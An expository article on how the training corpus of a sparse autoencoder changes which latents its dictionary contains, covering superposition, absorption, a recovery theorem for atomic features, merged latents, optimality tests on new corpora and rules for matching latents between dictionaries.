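# How the contents of a sparse autoencoder dictionary change with its training corpus

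## Sparse dictionaries and the text they are trained on

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can read. It produces a dictionary, which is a list of thousands or even millions of directions, each ideally standing for one concept, such as French text, an apostrophe or a legal citation. The directions depend on both the language model and the text that researchers choose to run it on, though researchers often treat the dictionary as a catalogue of what the model represents.

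### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, which carries information about the token and its context. Researchers collect these vectors at an activation site, which is a given component of a given layer. Most work uses either the residual stream, which is the running vector that each layer adds its output to, or the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is the block of artificial neurons inside a layer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied two small models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions.

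Such a vector is hard to read because each number in it often doesn't stand for one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction or variable that the model itself uses. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give every feature its own direction if the directions can overlap somewhat.

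The overlap causes interference, because an active feature makes others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the trade-off in a toy network with five features and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

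Researchers now dispute whether large language models work this way. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of an influential early vision model. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output and reports two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder latents.

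These results concern neurons, and the residual stream may be different. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP. If so, the case for using a dictionary depends on which part of the model the activations come from. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether directions correspond to concepts at all, since one vector, added to a model's activations at four different lengths, steered the model towards four different tasks. Researchers can compare two dictionaries without settling these questions, but the dispute is a good reason to distinguish a latent, which is a unit of the dictionary, from a feature of the model. Whether a latent corresponds to a feature is open in each case.

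### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation vector *h* and tries to reproduce it from a small number of latents. The encoder decides which latents fire and how strongly:

$$z(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here *z(h)* is a list of *m* numbers, one per latent, and *m* is the width of the dictionary. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the latents that fired:

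$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(h)\,d_i$$

Each *d<sub>i</sub>* is the decoder direction of latent *i*, and together these directions form the dictionary. The width is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on an MLP layer of 512 neurons.

In the older version of the method, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents:

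$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z(h)\|_1\,\right]$$

A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations. In the newer TopK version, the encoder keeps only the *k* largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the sparsity directly and need no penalty. With *k* = 64 and a width of 16,384, at most 0.4% of the latents fire on any one input.

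The training corpus enters the loss through the symbol 𝒟. Researchers run the corpus through the language model, keeping the model's weights fixed, to produce the vectors *h*, and the loss is an average over those vectors. Nothing else in the formula refers to the language model, so the autoencoder gets no information about how the model handles text outside the corpus.

A mixed corpus makes the dependence explicit. If a fraction *p* of the tokens comes from computer code and the rest from ordinary prose, the loss splits into two parts:

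$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}} = p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}} + (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prose}}$$

The autoencoder has only *m* latents for both. Raising *p* gives errors on code more weight in the loss, which can change the best way to use the latents. At *p* = 0, a dictionary could fail completely on code without increasing its loss. The training problem therefore differs between corpora even when the frozen model is the same, and how common a concept is in the corpus affects whether it gets a latent.

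### Splitting, absorption and dead latents

Even on a fixed corpus, latents do not exactly match the concepts a person would list. One reason is feature splitting, in which a single latent in a small dictionary splits into two or more narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. One dictionary splits "starts with the letter L" into two latents, one for tokens that begin with a lowercase *l* and one for tokens that begin with a capital *L*. Both are easy to interpret, and for some purposes the pair is more useful than a single latent.

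Absorption is more troublesome, because it leaves gaps in a latent that looks sound. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with *S* but not on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" fires there, and its decoder direction includes a component of the "starts with S" direction. When they switched off the "short" latent at that token, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect after they removed the "starts with S" component, so the "short" latent had been supplying the first-letter information in place of the general latent.

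The sparsity penalty explains why. Every instance of "short" starts with *S*, so one latent that carries both directions reconstructs the activation as well as two would, with a lower penalty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of this argument with two latents, in which full absorption leaves the reconstruction perfect and lowers the average penalty by exactly the fraction of inputs that contain the narrower concept. That fraction depends on the training corpus, so the incentive to absorb a concept can also vary with the text.

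A dictionary may also contain dead latents, which never fire across a large sample of text. They add nothing to the reconstruction, so the dictionary's nominal width overstates how much it holds. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these latents to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. Shi and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues in which up to 90% of latents died in wide dictionaries without countermeasures, while an improved training recipe held the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the text researchers check it on, which may not be the training corpus.

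### Three kinds of text

Any study of dictionaries involves text in three roles. The language model was trained on the pretraining text. The finished model was then run on the training corpus to produce the activations used to train the dictionary. Researchers also need text on which to observe when the latents fire, so they can label each latent or compare two dictionaries. To compare firing patterns, they have to run both dictionaries on the same text, called the evaluation text. Otherwise, differences between the texts will look like differences between the dictionaries.

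The roles are easy to confuse because one collection can fill all of them, as the Pile, a large public body of English-language text, often does. Bricken and colleagues trained their language model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile and their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from that model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia-160M, which was pretrained on the Pile. They trained their dictionaries on the Pile's first 8 billion tokens and counted how often each latent fired on 10 million tokens of it. Cunningham and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries on only the first 10,000 entries of the Pile, which gave about 7 million activations. In each case, the dictionary's training corpus resembles the text the model learned from. Training a dictionary for the same model on medical notes would remove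 that resemblance without changing the model.

The text used to label a direction can produce a misleading label even when the model and the direction stay fixed. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators looked at the sentences in each of several corpora that most strongly activated a single coordinate of BERT's output. For one coordinate, they confidently gave three incompatible descriptions, one for each of three corpora. A convincing description also didn't show that a coordinate was special, because annotators found patterns in 80% of the sentence sets for real coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% for sentences picked at random. So if a latent gets one label on news articles and another on scientific papers, the labelling text may account for the whole difference.

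### Changing only the corpus

To isolate the effect of the training corpus, researchers train two dictionaries on the same model at the same activation site, with the same width, sparsity, number of tokens and training recipe, and change only the corpus. The other settings must match because they have effects of their own. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries agree less as width grows, less as more latents fire at once, and more as training goes on. If researchers trained a wide dictionary on web text and a narrow one on code, they could not tell how much of the difference came from the corpus.

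At least one result is hard to interpret because the comparison was not fully controlled. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, built a reference dictionary by hand for a narrow task in GPT-2 small, working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. Autoencoders trained on text from the task came close to the reference on tests of how edits affect the model's behaviour, and autoencoders trained on the full pretraining distribution did worse on every test. The researchers attributed this gap to the closer match between text and task. But they had also searched more widely for good settings for the task-specific autoencoders, which took less compute to train, so some of the gap may come from better tuning.

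Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, come closer to the controlled design. They trained TopK dictionaries, all with the same width and sparsity setting, on datasets that draw on Wikipedia and on datasets that do not, then did the same with two randomly chosen groups of datasets. They studied embedding models, which produce one vector per passage, whereas an ordinary language model produces one per token.

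Even a perfectly controlled comparison needs a baseline, because training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose showed that changing only the random seed, with the same data in the same order, gives a partly different set of latents. Only disagreement beyond this level counts as a corpus effect.

The answer matters most to people who want to use a dictionary as an inventory of a model's features. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature and then use the list to check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. For that purpose, a missing entry matters as much as a present one. If an auditor finds no latent for deception, the model may have no such feature, or the training corpus may have contained too little deception for the autoencoder to learn a latent for it.

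Researchers can measure the influence of the corpus in three ways. The match rate is the share of one dictionary's latents that have a counterpart in a dictionary trained on a different corpus, under a stated matching rule. Coverage is the share of concepts on a fixed list that at least one latent in a dictionary detects in held-out text. Domain share is the fraction of a dictionary's live latents that belong to one subject area, such as code or biology.

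## Why different text produces different latents

A language model's activations usually contain more concepts than a dictionary has latents, so the dictionary omits some concepts and blends others. Which concepts it omits or blends depends largely on how often each concept appears in the training corpus and which concepts appear together.

### What a latent is worth

Suppose that each activation vector is a sum of concepts, and that each concept has its own direction of length one, at right angles to the others. If concept *i* is active with strength *s<sub>i</sub>* and the dictionary has no latent for it, the reconstruction misses that part of the vector, which adds *s<sub>i</sub>*² to the squared error. On inputs without the concept, the missing latent costs nothing. Averaging over the corpus gives the approximate value of a latent for concept *i*:

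$$V_i \approx p_i \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[s_i^2 \mid \text{concept } i \text{ is active}\right]$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the prevalence of the concept, the fraction of inputs on which it is active, and the other factor is its mean squared activation on those inputs. The corpus determines the prevalence, while the frozen language model largely determines the strength of the activation.

The formula ignores some smaller effects. If the directions of two missing concepts overlap, their errors partly add up or cancel when both are active. Under the loss given earlier, the sparsity penalty makes every latent a little less valuable by changing each *s<sub>i</sub>*² to (*s<sub>i</sub>* − λ/2)² for activations above λ/2. The decoder's constant term can also supply a concept that is active at the same strength on every input, so that concept needs no latent.

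The following table applies the formula to six concepts in two corpora. The numbers are invented, and each concept has the same mean squared activation in both.

| Concept | Mean squared activation | Prevalence in web prose | Value in web prose | Prevalence in code | Value in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verb | 4 | 10% | 0.40 | 1% | 0.04 |
| Place name | 5 | 5% | 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.02 |
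| Web address | 9 | 2% | 0.18 | 3% | 0.27 |
| Legal citation | 20 | 0.4% | 0.08 | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| Indentation | 4 | 0.5% | 0.02 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Function definition | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 4% | 0.40 |

With only three latents, the best dictionary for web prose covers past-tense verbs, place names and web addresses. The best dictionary for code covers indentation, function definitions and web addresses. The two dictionaries describe the same model but share only the web-address latent. On code, the prose dictionary would leave 79% of the total value unreconstructed, compared with 5% for the code dictionary.

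The overlap grows with width. With four latents the dictionaries share two, with five they share four, and with six they are identical. In this simple picture, the corpus matters only because the number of latents is limited.

In an equal mixture of the two corpora, each concept's value is the average of its values in the two corpora, and the top three are indentation, web addresses and past-tense verbs. Place names and function definitions lose the latents they had in the specialised dictionaries. Broadening the corpus while keeping the dictionary the same width can therefore remove concepts from the dictionary as well as add them.

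### The recovery theorem

Peng and colleagues have developed a mathematical theory of this selection. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, which is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. In their version, the model has a fixed list of *M* atomic features, or atoms, and every activation vector is a sum of them:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\,a_i$$

Each atom has a fixed direction *a<sub>i</sub>*, and at most *K* atoms are active on any input. The number of atoms, *M*, can be much larger than the number of dimensions, but no combination of up to 2*K* atoms must come close to cancelling out. Otherwise, two different sets of active atoms could produce nearly the same vector. The atoms are part of the model, so changing the corpus changes only how often they are active and in what combinations.

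The theorem also requires the corpus to be "regular". Exactly *K* atoms must be active on every input. When one atom is active, every other atom must have some minimum probability of being absent. Finally, the strengths of any given set of active atoms must vary across the whole range from 0 to 1, without large gaps or tight clusters.

Peng and colleagues use an analogy to explain why separate atoms tend to beat combinations under these conditions. Someone with a tiny vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent a single word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need another word meaning "without the sidewalk". Their vocabulary would then be as large as if they had chosen "tree" and "sidewalk", but their descriptions would be longer.

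To state the theorem, sort the atoms from most to least prevalent in the corpus. For a dictionary of width *m*, the tail mass is the total prevalence of all the atoms after the *m*-th:

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

The dictionary recovers atom *i* whenever

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

To recover an atom *a<sub>i</sub>*, the dictionary must have a decoder direction nearly parallel to it and a latent that fires on nearly the same inputs. The constant *C* depends on how close the match has to be and on the constants in the assumptions, but not on *m* or *M*. The dictionary's loss need only be within a constant factor of the best possible.

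The proof, which Peng and colleagues also checked by computer, begins with a dictionary made of the *m* most prevalent atoms. This dictionary makes errors only when a rarer atom is active, so its loss is at most *K* times the tail mass. A near-optimal dictionary's loss can't be much higher. If the trained dictionary accurately reconstructs all the inputs with the same *K* active atoms, some *K* of its directions must span almost the same space as those atoms.

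The last step isolates a single atom by comparing many of these sets. The sets that contain atom *i* share only that atom, because regularity ensures that every other atom is absent from some of them. The corresponding sets of latents then share exactly one latent, which matches atom *i*. This step fails for rare atoms, because a dictionary could reconstruct every input containing one badly and still have a low loss.

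Because the atoms are in order of prevalence, those that meet the condition form an unbroken run from the top of the list, which we can call the guaranteed prefix. If *P*(𝒟, *m*) is the guaranteed prefix for corpus 𝒟 at width *m*, two dictionaries of that width for the same model satisfy

$$\text{number of shared latents} \;\geq\; \left|\,P(\mathcal{D}, m) \cap P(\mathcal{D}', m)\,\right|$$

The dictionaries share at least the atoms that are in both guaranteed prefixes. This minimum can be zero if the most prevalent atoms in one corpus are all uncommon in the other. The theorem sets no upper limit on agreement, since an atom outside the prefix may still get a latent. The value calculation above, rather than the theorem, is therefore the reason to expect dictionaries to differ.

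### How weak the guarantee is

The guarantee covers few atoms even under favourable assumptions. Suppose prevalence follows a power law with exponent 2, so that the *i*-th most common atom has a prevalence proportional to 1/*i*². The tail mass beyond *m* is then roughly proportional to 1/*m*, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{i^2} \geq \frac{C}{m}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad i \leq \sqrt{\frac{m}{C}}$$

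For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, this gives 128/√*C* atoms. Even if *C* were 1, the guarantee would cover less than 1% of the dictionary, and doubling the number of atoms would take four times as many latents.

For any exponent α above 1, the guaranteed prefix grows like *m* to the power 1 − 1/α. Ignoring constants, a dictionary of 16,384 latents is guaranteed to recover about 25 atoms at an exponent of 1.5 and about 645 at an exponent of 3. At an exponent of 1 or below, the rare atoms together occur so often that the guarantee vanishes as the list of atoms grows. This could matter for ordinary text, where word frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1.

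The constant *C* weakens the guarantee further. The choices in the proof make *C* larger than 4(8*K*)<sup>*K*</sup>, which is more than 10<sup>15</sup> when *K* = 8. At an exponent of 2, a dictionary would then need more than 10<sup>15</sup> latents before the guarantee covered even the most prevalent atom. Peng and colleagues did not try to make *C* small, and they describe the guarantee as fairly weak.

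They also ran simulations with 4,096 known atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight atoms active on each input. The trained dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. One likely reason is that the theorem has to hold for every dictionary with a low enough loss, including odd ones that training would rarely find. In experiments on real embedding models, latents that were prevalent in both corpora were more likely to have a counterpart in the other dictionary. The theorem helps explain which latents should survive a change of corpus, but it can't predict how many will.

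### Concepts that appear together

Two corpora can contain the same concepts equally often and still produce different dictionaries, because the concepts occur in different combinations. In a legal corpus, for example, every court name might come with a case citation, with the strengths of the two concepts always in the same proportion. A single latent that points along their sum would reconstruct both perfectly, so a second latent wouldn't improve the reconstruction. If the concepts still appear together but their strengths vary independently, one latent is no longer enough, but many different pairs of directions reconstruct the data equally well. In either case, the corpus doesn't contain the information needed to find the two original directions.

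This is why the recovery theorem requires every atom to appear sometimes without each of the others. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) includes a theorem about when separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary, which makes the similar assumption that no two atoms always occur together. That theorem applies to one distribution of text at a time. Two concepts that are inseparable in legal opinions might be easy to separate in news articles, where reporters often mention a court without citing a case.

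Concepts that appear together only some of the time can also merge if the dictionary is too narrow. Take two concepts with perpendicular directions, each with a prevalence of 10% and an activation strength of 1. Their combined value is 0.20. Suppose that only one latent is available for both. A latent for either concept alone removes 0.10 of the error. A latent that points halfway between them removes half of the error when one concept appears alone, and all of it when they appear together. Leaving the sparsity penalty aside, the merged latent removes

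$$0.10 + q$$

where *q* is the fraction of inputs that contain both concepts. If they appear together on 8% of inputs, the merged latent removes 0.18 of the error, which is much better than a latent for one concept. If they never appear together, it removes 0.10, and merging has no advantage. The benefit of merging is therefore exactly the rate of co-occurrence, which depends on the corpus.

Such a merged latent is hard to match with any latent in another dictionary, because its cosine similarity (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) with each original concept is only 0.71. A dictionary trained on one corpus might have one latent for the pair while a dictionary trained on another has two, even though the model is the same and each concept is equally common in both corpora.

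A wider dictionary can often solve this problem. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes toy experiments with two correlated features. An autoencoder with a single latent mixed them, but one with two latents recovered both perfectly, whether they tended to occur together or apart, and with the same small sparsity penalty. However, the second autoencoder had a latent for every feature, and nobody knows how many latents a real language model would need.

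Peng and colleagues found merged directions in real dictionaries and call them "molecules". A dictionary of 4,096 latents for Google's Gemini embedding model had one latent that responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers, geometric transformations and the Transformers film franchise. They showed that its direction was close to a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary of 131,072 latents, in which these meanings had separate latents. The larger dictionary is only a stand-in for the true atoms, so its latents may themselves be mixtures.

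Merging becomes more complicated when one concept includes another. Suppose the model has atoms for pets, cats and dogs. With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of each animal. With two, the best pair is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent fires on all pets. The dictionary needs three latents to represent each atom separately. Peng and colleagues saw this pattern with words that begin with *a*. In a dictionary of 512 latents, the best latent for these words fired on 96% of the words beginning with *ab*. That fell to 24% with 2,048 latents and rose to 95% with 131,072. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more latents per input, so a tight limit on active latents probably caused much of it.

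The number of latents a dictionary gives to a group of related concepts depends on how much those latents help reconstruct the model's activations on the training corpus. A dictionary trained mostly on code could have enough latents to separate closely related programming concepts but so few for biology that it merges distinct biological concepts. Training mostly on biology text could reverse this. Similarly, the general concept of a pet might gain or lose its latent when the corpus changes, even if the model represents pets in the same way.

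### A dictionary outside its own corpus

A dictionary that suits one corpus may suit another poorly, and researchers can check this without training a second dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the latents must satisfy if no small change to them would lower the loss. The analysis uses the older form of the loss, which penalizes total activity.

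The main condition links the directions of the latents to their firing patterns. Each input on which a given latent is off yields a list of how far every other latent is above or below its own average activity, in units of that average. The convex hull of these lists is the set of all their weighted averages. In an optimal dictionary, this hull must contain the list of cosine similarities between the given latent's direction and all the other directions, with their signs reversed.

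For just two latents, the main requirement is much simpler. If the angle between their directions is θ, there must be at least one input on which the first latent is off and the second satisfies

$$\frac{\text{activation of the second latent}}{\text{its average activation}} \geq 1 - \cos\theta$$

If the directions are perpendicular, the right-hand side is 1, so the second latent must reach its average activation at least once while the first is off. This is easy to satisfy because the average includes all the inputs on which the second latent is off. But the condition always fails if the directions differ and the second latent fires *only* when the first does, as a latent for Labradors might with a latent for dogs. Training can remove such a pair through absorption.

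Dorrell tested the condition on a dictionary of 24,576 latents for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The dictionary was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. On about 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText, roughly 3,700 latents were active often enough to test, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, again with no violations.

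The same dictionary passed the pairwise test on English Wikipedia but failed it on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code. For example, one latent fires on foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it fires almost all the time, so some latents for grammar and punctuation fire only when it does. But on OpenWebText, one of those grammar latents fired 2,129 times, and the foreign-word latent was off for 2,115 of those.

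Python code creates a relationship between two latents that never fire together on OpenWebText. In English prose, one fires on stray spaces and the other on islands and beaches. On Python code, the first fires on indentation in general and the second only within nested indentation, so the label "islands and beaches" would be wrong there.

Dorrell also tested whether adding directions that the dictionary lacks would lower the loss. One measure divides the weakest penalty that would justify leaving them out by the penalty used in training, so a ratio above 1 is a violation. The ratio was between 0.19 and 0.35 on OpenWebText and on English, French and German Wikipedia. On code it ranged from 1.0 to 1.9 across dictionaries of different widths. The violation was clear with 768 latents but borderline with 24,576, which fits the idea that the choice of corpus matters less in wider dictionaries.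 The results also suggest that the French and German failures came from how the existing latents relate to one another, and that on code the dictionary was missing useful directions too.

If the condition fails on a new corpus, the dictionary can't be optimal for that corpus, and training it further on that corpus could lower the loss by changing the latents. A pass is weaker evidence because the condition is necessary for optimality but not sufficient. Dorrell applied the same dictionary to the layers just before and just after the one it came from and found no pairwise violations at either. Yet the share of variation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct rose from 14% to 30% at the earlier layer and 25% at the later one. The pass on English Wikipedia therefore doesn't show that a dictionary trained on Wikipedia would have the same latents.

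### How well the assumptions hold

Both theories describe dictionaries that are at or near an optimum, and real training may not get that close. Nelson and colleagues tested this on noiseless artificial data made from 4,096 known directions. The reconstruction error was 0.318 with the usual one-step encoder and 0.001 with an encoder that refines its output over five steps. The recovery theorem allows the loss to exceed the best possible by a constant factor, but a factor of about 300 would make the guarantee about 300 times more demanding. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the error fell only from 0.179 to 0.148. The theorem's assumption may therefore be reasonable for real models, although nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on their activations.

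The recovery theorem also assumes that no small group of directions in the trained dictionary nearly cancels out, which ordinary training doesn't enforce. Nelson and colleagues added a term to the loss that encourages a looser version of this condition. With this term, their measure of how far the Pythia dictionaries departed from the condition fell from 0.183 to 0.114.

This assumption strongly affects what should happen as dictionaries grow. Dorrell shows that, under a penalty on total activity, a dictionary with unlimited width can reach the lowest possible loss by giving every data point its own latent. If two latents fire on an input, a single latent pointing straight at that input can reconstruct it equally well with less total activity. Such a dictionary would be little more than a copy of the corpus. The theorem of Peng and colleagues excludes this outcome because, with so many overlapping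 directions, small groups of them would cancel out. The theorem also uses a fixed limit on the number of active latents instead of a penalty, so using two latents within that limit adds no more to the loss than using one. Whether extra width reduces the influence of the corpus may therefore depend on the type of autoencoder.

Real text also breaks the regularity conditions. Some passages involve many more concepts than others, so the number of active atoms is unlikely to be constant. Hierarchies break the condition that every atom sometimes appears without each of the others, since any text about a Labrador is also about a dog. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem for simple hierarchies in which each general atom has two specific ones. It guarantees that a dictionary recovers the firing patterns of all three if the family is prevalent enough, but the directions of the specific atoms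 are no longer unique, so a specific latent could have the same firing pattern in two dictionaries but a different direction in each.

The theorem also ranks atoms by prevalence alone, but only because it limits how much their strengths can differ. In the value formula, a rare concept that activates strongly can be worth more than a common one that activates weakly. The strengths may change with the corpus too, since a direction for French could be much more active in a French novel than in an English article that contains the word "résumé".

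The most basic assumption is that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues prove that if a model's activations have an exact sparse description in terms of atoms, and the atoms appear in enough combinations, that description is essentially the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that was equally exact would need at least twice as many active directions on some inputs. The proof doesn't show that a real model has such a description, and Peng and colleagues accept that a reader could doubt the premise because the conclusion is so strong.

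Peng and colleagues' experiments give the idea some support. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a counterpart in every larger dictionary they trained on the same data, up to 131,072 latents. A fixed list of atoms would explain this, but so would any strong pattern in the activations that training finds at every dictionary size. They used embedding models and left the residual streams of ordinary language models for future work.

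One reason to doubt the atomic theory is that some concepts seem to form curves or surfaces instead of separate directions. For example, the days of the year can form a circle. Peng and colleagues reply that a set of atoms can produce such a shape if neighbouring atoms tend to be active together. They projected the activations of twelve month-related latents to test whether these alone could reproduce the shape that dates form in the full embeddings. However, they chose the latents by exploring the data, so the test shows that the atomic theory can accommodate such shapes but not that it explains them better than the alternative.

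Nelson and colleagues describe that alternative, in which a sparse autoencoder approximates a curved surface with many small flat patches. If this is right, the corpus does more than select from features the model already has. A corpus full of summer dates could lead to many narrow latents for June and July and a few broad ones for the rest of the year, while a corpus about winter sports could do the opposite. Both dictionaries would describe the same circle of dates accurately, but they could have few latents in common, and neither would consist of the model's own features.

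## When two latents count as the same

To compute a match rate, researchers need a rule for deciding when a latent in one dictionary has a counterpart in another. Latents have no natural order, so latent 512 in one dictionary has no connection to latent 512 in the other. Researchers therefore compare every latent in one dictionary with every latent in the other. The match rate for the same two dictionaries can range from 0% to 100%, depending on which of the usual rules researchers use.

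### Matching by direction

Most studies compare decoder directions. Two dictionaries trained at the same activation site have directions in the same space, and each direction has length one, so the cosine similarity of latent *i* in one dictionary and latent *j* in the other is

$$s_{ij} = d_i \cdot d'_j$$

Opposite directions score −1. Peng and colleagues keep the sign, but *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ignores it, so opposite directions count as a perfect match. Keeping the sign makes more sense for latents whose activations are never negative, because two latents with opposite directions change the reconstruction in opposite ways.

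The following table gives invented cosines for two dictionaries of four latents each.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A4 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The simplest rule finds each latent's best match in the other dictionary and counts the latent as matched if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. All four latents in dictionary A pass, but A1 and A2 share the partner B1, and A3 and A4 share B3. Only three latents in dictionary B pass, because B4's best cosine similarity is 0.25. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with a threshold of 0.7, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts it from that paper. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*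 (2026) sets the threshold at 0.9 and averages the match rates from the two directions.

Some studies average the best cosines instead of applying a threshold, which gives the mean maximum cosine similarity. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) traces this measure to work by Sharkey and colleagues in 2022. In the example, it is 0.85 from A and 0.72 from B. An average doesn't show how many latents have a counterpart, since 0.85 could also come from three perfect matches and one at 0.40. Paulo and Belrose object that the measure lets many latents share one partner.

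They use the Hungarian algorithm instead, which gives every latent a different partner and maximizes the total cosine. Of the 24 possible pairings in the example, the best is A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 and A4–B4, with a total of 2.73. Only A1–B1 and A3–B3 reach 0.7, so the match rate is 50%. The threshold is still necessary because the algorithm pairs every latent, including A4, whose cosine with B4 is only 0.25.

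The Hungarian algorithm maximises the total cosine, whereas Peng and colleagues maximise the number of good pairs. They discard every pair below the threshold and find the largest set of remaining pairs in which no latent appears twice. In the example, this maximum matching has three pairs: A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3. It excludes the excellent match between A1 and B1 because including it would allow one fewer pair.

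As a stricter check, Peng and colleagues also use exclusive matching, which counts a pair only if neither latent has another partner above the threshold. No pair in the example qualifies. Lowering the threshold can never shrink the maximum matching, but it can shrink the exclusive matching by giving a paired latent another partner above the threshold. For example, A1–B1 and A3–B3 are exclusive pairs at a threshold of 0.85 but not at 0.7.

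Each latent also has an encoder direction, which largely determines which inputs activate it. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both runs and both cosines are at least 0.7. Suppose the encoder run pairs A1 with B1 at 0.80, A2 with B2 at 0.65, A3 with B4, and A4 with B3. A1 and A2 each have the same partner in both runs, but A2's cosines are too low, so only A1 is shared.

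| Rule, with a threshold of 0.7 | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| Best match, starting from A | 4 of 4 |
| Best match, starting from B | 3 of 4 |
| Maximum matching | 3 of 4 |
| Hungarian algorithm on decoder directions | 2 of 4 |
| Encoder and decoder runs agree, both cosines high | 1 of 4 |
| Exclusive matching | 0 of 4 |

For real dictionaries of equal width, the choice between these rules usually matters less than the example suggests. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched latents whether they matched them one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm or took each latent's best match. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of latents matched under the two rules, and the sets' intersection divided by their union was 0.978. Requiring exclusive matches barely changed the range of cross-corpus match rates that Peng and colleagues found, from 26–59% to 25–57%.

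The cosine requirement can matter much more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The encoder and decoder runs gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. The average cosine of the decoder pairs was 0.45, so many latents had a recognisable counterpart that pointed in a rather different direction. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares a dictionary trained on text from one domain with a Gemma Scope dictionary and reports more consistent results. Most latents with a high decoder cosine also had a high encoder cosine, although a smaller group had different partners in the two runs.

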